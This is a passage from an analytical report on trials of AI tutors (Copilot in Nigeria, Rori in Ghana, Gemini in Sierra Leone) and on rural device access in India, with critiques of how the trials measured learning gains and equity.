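Personalisation that helps only weak students tends to narrow the urban-rural gap if a larger share of rural students are weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of rural students and 20 per cent of urban students are far enough behind to gain 0.22 SD, and nobody else gains anything. If every school uses the program, the rural average rises by 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088 SD and the urban average by 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.044 SD. The gap narrows by 0.044 SD, even if nobody designed the program for rural students.

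Unequal access can cancel out rural students' larger gains. If all urban students have the program but only half of rural students do, both averages rise by 0.044 SD and the gap stays the same. If fewer than half of rural students have it, the gap widens. If only the larger, better-equipped rural schools can house a computer lab, the students furthest behind may be the last to get the program.

An AI tool does not have to favour weak students, either. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more from lessons with Google's Gemini.

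### A phone in the house

Outside school, rural Indian students are most likely to use AI on a smartphone. The share of rural households with a smartphone rose from 36 per cent in 2018 to 84 per cent in 2024, according to PrintWeek's *ASER 2024*. In 2024, ASER Centre's nationwide household survey asked rural 14- to 16-year-olds about smartphones for the first time.

| Measure, ages 14 to 16 | Boys | Girls |
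|---|---|---|
| Smartphone at home | almost 90% | almost 90% |
| Know how to use one | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Could bring one to the survey | 70.2% | 62.2% |
| Own one, among those who can use one | 36.2% | 26.9% |

Boys and girls are equally likely to live in a home with a smartphone, but girls are less likely to own one or to be able to get hold of one when asked. The third row, which includes phones borrowed from neighbours, may be the best guide to whether a student could use a chatbot on a given day. It still overstates access, because lending a phone for a few minutes while a surveyor waits is easier than lending it for an hour every evening.

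Among rural 14- to 16-year-olds who could use a smartphone, 57 per cent had used one for an educational activity in the past week and 76 per cent for social media. Since 82.2 per cent of the age group could use one, about 47 per cent of the whole group had used a phone for learning that week. Boys and girls reported similar educational use. Those who had not used a phone for learning may have had none when they wanted to study, or may have preferred to do something else. The survey does not show which, and because it covers only rural areas, it also cannot show how far rural teenagers are behind urban ones.

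Newer figures suggest that skills still lag behind access. Amar Ujala's *भारत में डिजिटल सुविधाएं बढ़ीं* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article on a report by India's central bank, reports that 83 per cent of Indian homes have internet but that 40 per cent of rural Gen Z cannot use email.

Sharing a device also makes it harder for software to adapt to each user. Mindspark gave each student a login even when two shared a laptop. If three siblings use one chatbot account on their mother's phone, the chatbot may have no reliable way to tell a 9-year-old's question from a 15-year-old's.

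### What volunteers expect of chatbots

Goyal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on K-12 Education in Rural India*, interviewed 23 university students who volunteer as teachers. Most taught in rural schools around Pilani, a town in Rajasthan, and one or two taught in Delhi. Fifteen said the internet at their schools was unreliable, and 11 said the cost of devices and data was a problem. One said many families could not afford "consistent data or even a device for every child". The volunteers thought students used phones mainly for entertainment, a view that broadly fits ASER Centre's figures.

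Several volunteers said language was another barrier because students struggled with English, including the English terms in their textbooks. Goyal and colleagues note that many AI tools work mainly in English or Hindi, while rural students are often more comfortable in a regional language. Another volunteer thought AI could help by translating between teachers and students. AI could be a barrier or a help, depending on how well the chatbot handles the student's own language.

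Difficulty with reading is a separate problem from the language barrier. Twelve volunteers said their students struggled with basic literacy and numeracy. Goyal and colleagues are developing an app with voice and image search. It is meant to work on slow connections and to explain textbook problems in regional languages where possible.

Goyal and colleagues cite the capability approach to argue that students need financial and social support as well as technology, but they did not measure what any student could do with a chatbot. After the interviewers explained the project, the volunteers mostly predicted what AI might do. No schoolchildren, parents or full-time teachers took part. The paper is also careless in places, attributing the same remark, that AI "sometimes kills my creativity", to three different participants. The interviews help identify possible obstacles, but the counts are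 poor evidence of how common those obstacles are.

### A chatbot on the classroom smartboard

One way to avoid relying on shared phones is to have the teacher use the chatbot. Sajal Bhardwaj and Aditi Bhutoria of the management school IIM Calcutta tried this in Rajasthan government schools between December 2025 and February 2026 (*Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning*, AEA RCT Registry, 2026). Teachers of grades 7 and 9 used a customised version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, on classroom smartboards to revise mathematics and science before the annual exams. The chatbot produced explanations and practice questions at three levels of difficulty. Students did not need a device or a home internet connection, and unlike Mindspark, the tool followed the syllabus of their enrolled grade.

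The chatbot did need a teacher with time to use it. Bhardwaj and Bhutoria randomly assigned 22 schools to the chatbot and 21 to ordinary revision. Seven of the chatbot schools dropped out before the trial began because the government had assigned their teachers to update the electoral roll. No comparison schools dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be alike. They registered the trial in June 2026, after collecting the data, and have not posted results in the registry.

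## Chatbot tutors in Nigeria and Ghana

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 per cent of people in West Africa have a home computer and a good internet connection, but about 90 per cent own a mobile phone and live within reach of a 3G signal. Two programmes in the region let students use a chatbot without needing equipment at home. Students in Nigeria used Microsoft Copilot in school computer labs, and students in Ghana used a mathematics tutor called Rori on phones they picked up at school.

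### A session in the computer lab

The Nigerian programme ran for six weeks in June and July 2024 at nine public schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it for the World Bank. The students were in their first year of senior secondary school and typically 15. The researchers chose schools that already had computer labs, and the programme's budget paid for data and some equipment. The schools connected to the internet through routers and the mobile network. The connection and the electricity often failed, but students could use the chatbot for most of the sessions.

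Sessions took place after school, up to twice a week, and lasted 90 minutes. About 30 students attended at a time, with each pair sharing a computer. In the first session, students were introduced to Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and warned that it could invent facts. Each later session covered one topic from the English syllabus. The teacher gave the pairs an opening prompt, and they continued the conversation by asking questions, doing exercises and getting feedback. The project team wrote the prompts to make Copilot act as a tutor instead of supplying answers, and to include names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria.

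Teachers walked around the room, kept pairs on task and suggested follow-up questions from a guide, but did not teach the topic. All had completed three days of training. The programme needed a lot of adult time. Its budget lists 55 tutors and monitors, including backups, or one for every 12 students.

### What the students gained

Fifty-two per cent of the eligible students volunteered. The researchers used a lottery to offer the sessions to 657 of them, and the other 671 had ordinary lessons only. Both groups took a multiple-choice test on paper as the programme ended. The last column of the table gives extra weight to students who resemble those who missed the final tests.

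| Test | Effect of being offered the sessions | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Combined test | 0.31 SD | 0.27 SD |
| English questions | 0.24 SD | 0.19 SD |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 SD | 0.10 SD |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 SD | 0.13 SD |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 0.23 SD in English. This is more informative than the 0.31 SD gain on the combined test, which included questions about AI, a topic the comparison students had no sessions on. Students in the programme also did better on the school exam, which covered the whole year's English, so the programme seems to have done more than prepare them for the researchers' own test.

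Thirty-six per cent of the students offered the sessions missed the researchers' test, as did 50 per cent of the comparison group. Reweighting can correct only for differences the researchers recorded, such as earlier exam scores. They also calculated a best and a worst case by removing the surplus test-takers from the Copilot group, assuming first that these were its weakest students and then that they were its strongest. They report that the English gain stays between 0.20 and 0.24 SD. That range looks too narrow, because with these completion rates the method should remove about 22 per cent of the Copilot group's test-takers. Cutting the top 22 per cent from a bell-shaped set of scores lowers the average by about a third of an SD, so in the worst case the missing students could account for the entire gain.

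The result also depends heavily on one school. Without Idia College, which had about a third of the sample, the effect on the combined test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to a loss of statistical power, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise, not systematically smaller. Students at the other eight schools may have gained less than those at Idia College.

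### Attendance

On average, students attended 72 per cent of the sessions they were offered, or about 13 hours in total. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* lists flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs among the reasons for absence. A student who had to work in the afternoon had a place on the programme but no real opportunity to use it.

Each day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.03 SD on the combined test. De Simone and colleagues extend this trend to a 36-week school year and predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. A gain of 2.2 SD would put an average student ahead of more than 98 per cent of the others. This is a very optimistic forecast from six weeks of data. In Rajasthan, Mindspark's effect on mathematics grew by only about half in the year after the first results. *How Is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income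 Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) describes a similar slowdown in a Kenyan trial of the learning software EIDU, where the effect was smaller in the second part.

### Which students gained most

Students with higher marks before the programme gained more from it. On the combined test, a student one SD above the average on the previous term's exam gained about 0.46 SD, and a student one SD below it gained about 0.16 SD. Stronger students also attended about a third of a day more, but this explains only 0.01 SD, so they must have learned more from each session. Students from better-off families also gained more. De Simone and colleagues heard that many poorer students had rarely or never used a computer before the programme.

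Toyama's amplification argument predicts this pattern, and the researchers measured students' marks beforehand, which a fair test of the argument requires. Mindspark, by contrast, benefited weak students at least as much as strong ones. The difference may be because students using Copilot have to read its explanations and think of good questions.

Girls gained about 0.38 SD on the combined test. The estimate for boys was −0.04 SD, but fewer than a quarter of the students were boys, so the margin of error is wide, from roughly −0.4 to 0.3 SD. De Simone and colleagues advise caution about this difference because it partly reflects one girls-only school that had done worse than the others before the programme, so girls elsewhere may not have had the same advantage over boys.

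### The chatbot or the extra lessons

The comparison students had no after-school programme, so the gains might have come from extra time with teachers or from access to computers, as Adam and Lester point out. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, a blog post by three of the trial's researchers, acknowledges that they "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone". They think the chatbot mattered a great deal, because other tutoring programmes in the region have often had smaller effects despite smaller groups and more teaching time. But those programmes had different students and tests, so the comparison is weak.

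A third group with the same teachers, topics and hours but no chatbot would have helped settle the question, as the workbook group did in the Chinese software trial. But some teachers in the Nigerian trial let comparison students into the sessions, especially in the first weeks, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

### "Years of typical learning"

In *From chalkboards to chatbots*, the World Bank team described the results as "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". The calculation is a single division:

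**equivalent years = effect of the programme ÷ average gain in an ordinary school year**

Both quantities are in standard deviations (SD). De Simone and colleagues convert 0.24 SD to 1.5 years and 0.31 SD to 2 years, which implies that Nigerian students gain only about 0.16 SD in an ordinary year. The same effect converts to more "years" where students normally learn less. Researchers also use very different figures for an ordinary year, as the claims for four programmes show.

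| Programme | Effect | Stated equivalent | Implied gain in an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, English, Nigeria | 0.24 SD | 1.5 years | 0.16 SD |
| Rori, mathematics, Ghana | 0.36 SD | about 1 year | 0.36 SD |
| ConveGenius adaptive software, India | 0.43 SD | 1.9 years | 0.23 SD |
| EIDU, pre-primary, Kenya | 0.53 SD | 7 months | about 0.9 SD |

The Kenyan software had the largest effect and has the smallest stated equivalent, because Adam and Lester converted it with a British guideline.

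The conversion also makes short programmes look more effective than they are. Researchers can test a six-week course on the few topics it covered, before students have had time to forget them. In Benin City, the last sessions took place on 11 July and the test on 11 and 12 July. An ordinary year's gain is spread over a whole syllabus and includes only what students still know after holidays and months of forgetting. On the broader school exam, the reweighted gain of 0.13 SD equals about 0.8 years at the same rate. The students' improvement looks large compared with how little students usually learn, but it does not mean they covered two years of English in 13 hours.

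De Simone and colleagues also express the English gain in years of schooling at the standard of a top-performing country. It equals 0.3 years if the gain lasts one year and 0.9 years if it lasts through the three years of school the students had left. Nobody has reported whether it lasted.

The trial's cost-effectiveness figures depend on similar assumptions. The programme cost $48 per student, which De Simone and colleagues convert to 3.2 equivalent years of schooling per $100. They also estimate that it would return 161 to 260 times its cost in higher wages, using Kenyan data on how test scores affect pay and assuming that the benefit lasts through a 40-year career. The costs include wear on the computers during the pilot but not electricity or school buildings, so a school without a lab would have to spend much more.

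### Evidence from a city

All nine schools in this trial were in Benin City, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about rural schools. De Simone and colleagues recommend testing the programme in rural areas. A rural trial would have to work in schools without computer labs and with teachers who may live too far away to stay late. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a later trial in Port Loko District, outside the capital of Sierra Leone.

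If Edo State offered the Copilot programme only at schools that already had labs, it could widen the urban-rural gap. Suppose every urban school had a lab and no rural school did, 52 per cent of urban students volunteered, and being offered a place raised the volunteers' English scores by 0.24 SD. The urban average would rise by 0.52 × 0.24 = 0.12 SD and the rural average would not change, so the gap would grow by the same amount.

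### How Rori works

Rori needs much less equipment. Rising Academies, a West African school network, developed it to teach mathematics through WhatsApp. The course has more than 500 short lessons that follow an international list of mathematics skills. Each has an explanation and practice questions. A student who struggles with a question gets a hint, then a worked solution.

Rising Academies' *About Rori* specifies a smartphone, so the "basic mobile devices" that Henkel and colleagues say Rori works on do not include phones limited to calls and texts. Rori runs on cheap smartphones with a slow connection, because text messages use far less data than videos.

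Language models had a limited role in the version of Rori that students used in the first trial. They helped Rori interpret answers and questions in everyday language, so students did not have to choose from a menu of buttons. The Learning Agency's *5 questions with the developers of the math chatbot rori* adds that Rori uses AI to determine how difficult the problems should be. The lessons came from a fixed curriculum, so Rori was closer to adaptive software with a chat window than to Copilot, which writes its explanations during the conversation.

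*Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes a new feature of the tutor, a conversation generated by GPT-3.5 that encouraged students to believe practice could make them better at mathematics. Students first tried it in class in December 2023, more than three months after the trial's final test, so the trial is not evidence about this feature. Students in class completed 60 per cent of conversations, while users outside school completed 39 per cent after its later release. The two versions differed slightly, but the drop is consistent with the low voluntary use of AI tutors in American schools.

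Students who use a chatbot at home also have no teacher to notice a worrying message. Levonian and Henkel's system checked every message and was designed to end the conversation and alert staff if a student seemed to be in danger. The system flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 of the 54,384 messages students sent in the first months after release. None of the chatbot's own messages was objectionable, but in three borderline cases it ignored or sidestepped a student's message that called for correction.

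### The first Rori trial

Henkel and colleagues tested Rori in 11 Rising Academies schools in Ghana, five chosen at random to use it and six for comparison. Students at the five schools used Rori on a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher there to solve technical problems. Both groups took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Average scores rose from 20.3 to 25.4 in the Rori group and from 20.2 to 22.3 in the comparison group. The Rori group improved by about 3 questions more than the comparison group, or 0.36 standard deviations.

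The researchers report this as highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats the 477 students as independent even though the lottery was among 11 schools. Students at one school share teachers and timetables, so 43 students from the same school provide less information than 43 students from different schools. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by:

**1 + (students per school − 1) × similarity of scores within schools**

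The team later estimated this similarity at 0.09 for scores on the first test. With about 43 students per school, the formula gives 1 + 42 × 0.09 ≈ 4.8, which makes the margin of error √4.8 ≈ 2.2 times as wide as before. Allowing for the small number of schools widens it further, and the gain could then be anywhere from about zero to 6 questions. This estimate is rough, because improvement may be more or less similar within schools than the first scores were. Still, the evidence is much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

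Dropout is a problem here too. In the Rori group, 30 per cent of students who took the first test missed the second, compared with 20 per cent in the comparison group. Those who missed it had lower first scores on average. The trial measured each student's improvement, which reduces the bias but does not remove it if the missing students would have improved less than the others. The Rori group also had extra mathematics practice during study hall, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra practice.

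The schools were part of the network that built Rori, and one of the lead researchers worked there. Henkel and colleagues don't report how many of the schools were rural. They estimate that Rori could cost as little as $5 per student per year, including phones, data and the language model.

### Ordinary schools in Ghana

*AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (Asiedu, Henkel and Horne-Robinson, 2024) is the registry entry for a second study, planned to test whether Rori would work without the frequent monitoring visits of the first. The plan covered five government schools, four low-cost private schools and eight Rising Academies schools, with about 2,500 students in grades 6 to 9. Treatment classes were to use Rori for at least an hour a week from February to May 2025. The entry contains no results.

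Even if Rori worked as well as before, the study might not detect it. By its own power calculation, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.49 SD or more. It would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 SD. The schools were all in one neighbourhood, which makes them easier to compare with one another but rules out a comparison between rural and urban areas.

A larger trial should be more informative. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes plans for a trial with about 8,100 students in 45 Ghanaian schools, randomly assigned by classroom. The researchers say they learned from the second study how to keep comparison students from using the tool.

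### Designing for weak connections and shared phones

Copilot needed a live internet connection and a registered account for each user, whereas Rori needed only WhatsApp and enough signal to send a message. Problems creating Copilot accounts disrupted the first weeks in Benin City. Text messages (SMS) work without any internet. Henkel and colleagues mention M-Shule, which teaches English, Kiswahili and mathematics by SMS in Kenya. They also cite research on another phone-based programme that produced no learning gains.

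Schools can keep costs down by having students share phones. In the second Ghanaian study, phones were to stay at school, and the *Pre-analysis plan for AEA Registry (03.12.2024)* (2024) includes building cages to store them. In a hypothetical school, 30 phones used for 25 hours a week could give 750 students an hour each. Students then don't depend on a phone that a parent or brother needs in the evening, but they can use Rori only in their allotted hour, not when they get stuck on homework. A phone at home would in principle give them more freedom, though they might study less.

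Developers can point to many users of such tools. Rori now runs on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's *Rising Academies' chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude* reports an effect of 0.3 SD alongside the number of students reached. Most of those students were not in a trial, and the effect comes from an earlier version of the tool. Africa Practice, a consultancy, reports that more than a million students use FoondaMate, a study tool on WhatsApp and Messenger. It also describes GlobeDock Academy, an Ethiopian service designed to work offline first. These examples show that AI tools can run on cheap phones and poor connections, but user numbers do not show how much students learned.

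### Offline models and local languages

A model that runs on a phone needs no connection once it is installed. But it must be small enough to fit, and small models tend to hold less information, particularly about places and languages that are rare online. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) compares models on questions about African cultures. Another language model graded the answers to one set of open-ended questions. On that set, Gemma 3n, which Google designed for phones, scored 11 for Hausa, 16 for Igbo and 21 for Yoruba, the three largest languages of Nigeria. Google's much larger Gemini scored 26, 36 and 44. A 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, too big for a phone, did worse than Gemma 3n on Igbo and Yoruba, so a somewhat larger offline model is not necessarily better.

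These questions are a poor guide to mathematics teaching, where knowledge of local culture matters less. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes a test closer to what a tutor does. It covers models that anyone can download and run, adapted to Wolof, a language of Senegal and the Gambia. The test has 250 primary-school mathematics problems in Wolof, and the model must reply to each with the exact number. A model could pass and still be unable to explain a mistake clearly to a ten-year-old in Wolof.

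## Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

In October 2025, teachers in Port Loko District, outside Sierra Leone's capital, began using Google's chatbot Gemini in some of their mathematics lessons. Google ran the trial with Fab AI, an organisation that works on educational technology for the students who learn least. It covered 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. On average, students who used Gemini learned more mathematics than students in ordinary classes, and those who were already good at it gained the most. Extra study time is a less likely explanation for these gains than for those in Nigeria, because these students used Gemini during lessons, while the Nigerian students used Copilot after school.

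### How the lessons worked

Students used a feature of Gemini called Guided Learning, which asks questions and gives hints instead of supplying answers. The researchers set up the accounts so that students could not switch to ordinary chat. Each lesson had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the topic and checked what students already knew.
2. Students worked on the topic with Gemini in pairs.
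3. The class discussed what they had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

Teachers prepared an opening prompt for students to type and wrote the beginnings of useful questions on the chalkboard. They learned to mention the students' grade and country in the prompt so that Gemini's answers would suit the class. Students worked in pairs, with each pair sharing a tablet or desktop computer. One student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson.

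All the mathematics teachers had five to six hours of training in one day. The researchers then randomly assigned classrooms of the same grade in each school to Gemini or ordinary lessons, with 24 classrooms in each group. Many teachers taught classes in both groups. The Gemini classes were supposed to use it in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total.

Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. About 76 per cent of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question and 2 per cent a solution. Conversations in which students mainly wanted answers accounted for 25 per cent of messages in the first week and 6 per cent in the last. One of Google's own models did this classification.

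### Equipment and location

Google does not report who paid for the devices or the internet connections. The project probably supplied at least some of the equipment, because the Gates Foundation and Google.org, the company's charitable arm, supported the trial, and Google's report refers to "trial devices". EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, stationed a monitor at each school throughout the trial. The monitors charged the devices, fixed technical problems and reported urgent ones to the researchers.

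Most schools in the country would have struggled to run these lessons without such help. EdTech Hub (2020), a research partnership, reported that 33.7 per cent of senior secondary schools had electricity and 7.8 per cent had internet. The figures for primary schools were 5.6 and 0.6 per cent. These numbers are several years old and do not cover junior secondary schools separately.

Google also gives no figures on how rural the 12 schools were. They were outside the capital, but a district can contain both towns and remote villages. The schools averaged four participating classrooms, and a school with only one class per grade could not have been split into Gemini and ordinary classes. The smallest schools were therefore probably not included. This matters because teachers are scarcest in remote places. EdTech Hub's *Sierra Leone* describes shortages at remote schools and too many applicants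 for urban posts.

### The average effect

Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Students took the tests on paper, so the scores measure what they could do without a chatbot. Half the questions covered that term's topics, and the other half broader or earlier material.

The intention-to-treat effect was 0.258 SD (95 per cent interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google converts this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, a conversion with the same weaknesses as the "years of learning" claimed for the Nigerian programme.

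The researchers also estimated the effect in two other ways.

| Method | Students | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare final scores only | 1,637 | 0.216 SD | about −0.06 to 0.49 |
| Adjust for first-test scores | 1,423 | 0.258 SD | 0.027 to 0.488 |
| Compare each student's change in score | 1,423 | 0.317 SD | about 0.02 to 0.61 |

The estimates differ mainly because students in the Gemini classes happened to start about 0.12 SD behind the others in their school and grade. Comparing final scores makes no adjustment for this gap, and comparing changes in scores adjusts for all of it. The middle method adjusts only for the part that would normally have remained at the end of term, about a quarter.

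The trial's analysis plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, named the first two estimates together as the main results. Google's summary gives only the second, and the first is not statistically significant. The two are close, however, and adjusting for earlier scores usually makes an estimate more precise. The lessons probably helped on average, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.257 SD or more, according to the plan, and significant effects in trials with limited statistical power tend to be overestimates.

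Dropout is a smaller problem here than in Nigeria. Among students who took the first test, 93 per cent of those in the Gemini classes and 91 per cent of those in the ordinary classes also took the last one.

### Counting the hours

Sixty-nine per cent of students in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours. Google compares this with the roughly 5 per cent of people who typically take up a new educational technology tool voluntarily, but these students were in lessons where their teacher had told them to use Gemini. Fab AI also counted hours by attendance, so a student who sat beside a partner and did nothing would still have reached the target. The figure does show that schools held the lessons and students came, which is an achievement where the power often fails.

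For students who completed the 12 hours, the estimated effect was 0.380 SD. The calculation is roughly:

**effect of reaching 12 hours = average effect of being in a Gemini class ÷ share reaching 12 hours = 0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37 SD**

The small difference from 0.380 comes from the full statistical model. Dividing in this way assumes that students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, which is unlikely for a student who attended for 11. Google also used the trial to estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, or 0.19 SD for 12 hours, which is half of 0.380. This second estimate assumes that every hour is equally useful.

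The lottery decided which classes got Gemini, but not how many hours they used it, so neither figure shows that more hours would produce more learning. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, relies on the larger estimate for its claim of 1.8 to 2.5 years' progress among students who met the target.

Some classrooms logged more than the 24 hours timetabled for mathematics over eight weeks, so a few classes may have had extra mathematics.

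### Who gained

Students who started with better mathematics gained more. Google's estimate can be written as a line, with the starting score in SD above or below the mean:

**effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting score**

A student who started one SD above the mean gained 0.445 SD (0.250 + 0.195), about eight times the 0.055 SD (0.250 − 0.195) that a student who started one SD below the mean gained from the same lessons.

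This example assumes that the starting scores are centred on the mean, which is very nearly true, and that the relationship is a straight line, which nobody has shown. On that line, the estimated effect is zero at 1.28 SD below the mean and negative below that, which would mean the lessons harmed the weakest students, perhaps one in 15. There are too few such students to be confident of this. Even the estimate for a student one SD below the mean is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a gain of about 0.3 SD.

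The expected final gap between students who started with high and low scores was about twice as large with Gemini as without it. If two students in the same school and grade started one SD above and one SD below the mean, they would be expected to finish 0.37 SD apart in ordinary classes and 0.76 SD apart in Gemini classes. Both gaps are much smaller than the original 2 SD because test scores are partly luck, so students with extreme scores tend to be closer to average on the next test.

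Fab AI's plan listed English comprehension, grade, sex and age as the characteristics to examine, but not starting mathematics level. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because a pattern this strong would appear only about twice in 1,000 trials if starting level made no difference. Stronger students also gained more in the Nigerian trial.

It is less clear how much of the pattern held among classmates. The effect was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7, a difference that Google reports in an appendix but does not discuss. Both grades took the same tests, so grade 8 students probably had higher starting scores on average, and some of the advantage of "stronger" students may be an advantage of being in grade 8. About 35 per cent of the variation in starting scores was between classrooms, mostly because they were in different schools or grades, and the other 65 per cent was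 among classmates. Gaps within classrooms therefore probably widened, but Google gives no estimate that compares only classmates.

The grade 7 result is shaky because it comes from just 16 classrooms. These classrooms were also unusual. Google did not allow children under 13 to use Gemini, so the researchers planned to move younger students to another class during Gemini lessons and left out some classrooms that had many of them.

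Girls and boys gained similar amounts from the Gemini lessons. In ordinary classes, girls finished the term about 0.3 SD behind boys who had started with the same mathematics score. In Gemini classes, they finished about 0.23 SD behind, but this narrowing of the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Gaps between places and gaps within classrooms

A programme can narrow the score gap between a poor district and a richer one while widening the gap among the poor district's own students. In an example with invented starting scores, half the students in the poor district start 0.5 SD above its mean and half start 0.5 SD below it, while the richer district's mean is 0.6 SD higher. Only the poor district gets the lessons, and its students gain what Google's line predicts.

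| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Richer district's average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Poor district's average | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Poor district's stronger half | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Poor district's weaker half | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| **Gap between the districts** | **0.60** | **0.35** |
| **Gap between the two halves** | **1.00** | **1.20** |

The gap between the districts shrinks by 0.25 SD, while the gap within the poorer district grows by 0.20 SD. The weaker half of that district's students are better off than before and closer to the richer district's average, but further behind their classmates.

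How much this should worry a ministry depends on what the scores are for. If the aim is for everyone to be able to do basic arithmetic, the weaker students' gain of 0.15 SD counts as progress, though small. If the two halves later compete for limited places at senior secondary school, the weaker half may have a worse chance than before, even though they know more. The district average alone would not show this.

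The gap between districts narrows in the example because the richer district gets nothing. If the richer district used the same lessons and the same line applied there, its average student, starting at 0.60, would gain 0.250 + 0.195 × 0.60 ≈ 0.37 SD, compared with 0.25 SD in the poor district. The gap would then grow from 0.60 to about 0.72 SD. The trial had no urban comparison, so it cannot show whether the line holds in other places. Students in a city might gain less because their ordinary lessons are better, as the substitute prediction implies.

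Little other research can settle this. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of causal studies, found that the effect of AI on educational equity was still largely unexamined.

### Why the weaker students gained less

Google notes that new educational tools often widen achievement gaps. It suspects that motivation, digital literacy and reading literacy are the main barriers for students who start behind. It does not expect more accurate or more personalised AI to solve the problem by itself, and says lessons and activities will also have to change.

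After the trial, the researchers held four focus groups, each with four or five teachers from the Gemini classes. The teachers described obstacles that arose in different places.

| Obstacle | Teachers who raised it | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Students' reading and writing | 11 | Personal conversion factor |
| Internet and electricity failures | 9 | Environmental conversion factor |
| Different questions or answers on different screens | 5 | The tool |
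| Too few devices for students to work alone | 4 | The resource itself |
| Gemini's long responses | 3 | The tool |
| Students' inexperience with technology | 2 | Personal conversion factor |

One teacher said the class was hard to control because so many students called for help with reading. Two suggested that Gemini read its answers aloud. Another had seen Gemini teach the laws of indices in Krio, the country's common language, so English may not always be a barrier.

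Students with low reading scores gained about as much as better readers. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an influence of reading as strong as that of students' starting level in mathematics. This counts against Google's suggestion that reading explains much of the inequality, but it does not mean the teachers were wrong. Working in pairs may have partly made up for weak reading. Nine teachers said they put a stronger student with a weaker one, so a student who could not follow the screen often sat beside someone who could. Basu and Foster's model describes a similar benefit for people who cannot read but live with someone who can.

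A partner can read a question aloud but cannot easily teach years of missed mathematics. One teacher said that some students did not know their times tables, yet they worked on the same topic as the rest of the class because the teacher had to keep everyone together. When Gemini's answers strayed from the topic, another teacher told students to go back and type it again: "So we all should learn the same thing." In Rajasthan, the version of Mindspark that could go back several grades helped the weakest students more than the version limited to their own grade. The Gemini lessons may have resembled the limited version, even though Gemini could have explained earlier material.

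Pairing could also have made the inequality worse if the stronger student did most of the thinking. Because two students shared each conversation, the researchers could not match messages to individual scores to check this.

The trial equalised an unusual number of conditions, since students in the same Gemini class had the same teacher, time, equipment and technical help. Their prior learning still appears to have determined how much they gained. In capability-approach terms, prior mathematics was a personal conversion factor, and equal access to Gemini did not make up for gaps in it. Students with such gaps might benefit more from remedial lessons beforehand, or from Gemini sessions set at each pair's level, than from another tablet.

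### What other schools could expect

The trial tested a package of better-prepared lessons, pair work, class discussion and Gemini. Google acknowledges this and calls the teachers' contribution essential. A comparison group with the same preparation and pair work but no chatbot would have shown how much Gemini added. The measured effect was probably smaller because teachers of Gemini and ordinary classes planned lessons together, and because one teacher of an ordinary class gave students extra lessons outside school hours.

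The researchers had also planned to study whether teachers' knowledge of mathematics made a difference. The trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), includes plans to test teachers as well as students. An early version of the plan, *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)*, proposed comparing teachers who knew more mathematics with those who knew less. Google's report does not include that comparison, which would have directly tested whether Gemini substitutes for teachers' expertise or complements it.

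Google developed the product, helped design the trial and wrote the report. The outside test-writers, random assignment and plan made in advance limit how far this could have biased the results, but Google's announcement is more enthusiastic than the evidence justifies. For example, Ghahramani says that students reported enjoying mathematics more, whereas the report has only their teachers' impressions. The announcement does acknowledge that the strongest students benefited most.

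Students took the final test at the end of about eight weeks of lessons. Nobody knows whether the gains lasted, or whether the weaker students would have caught up once they were used to the tool. Google does not report the cost per student, which would have to include a full-time monitor at every school.

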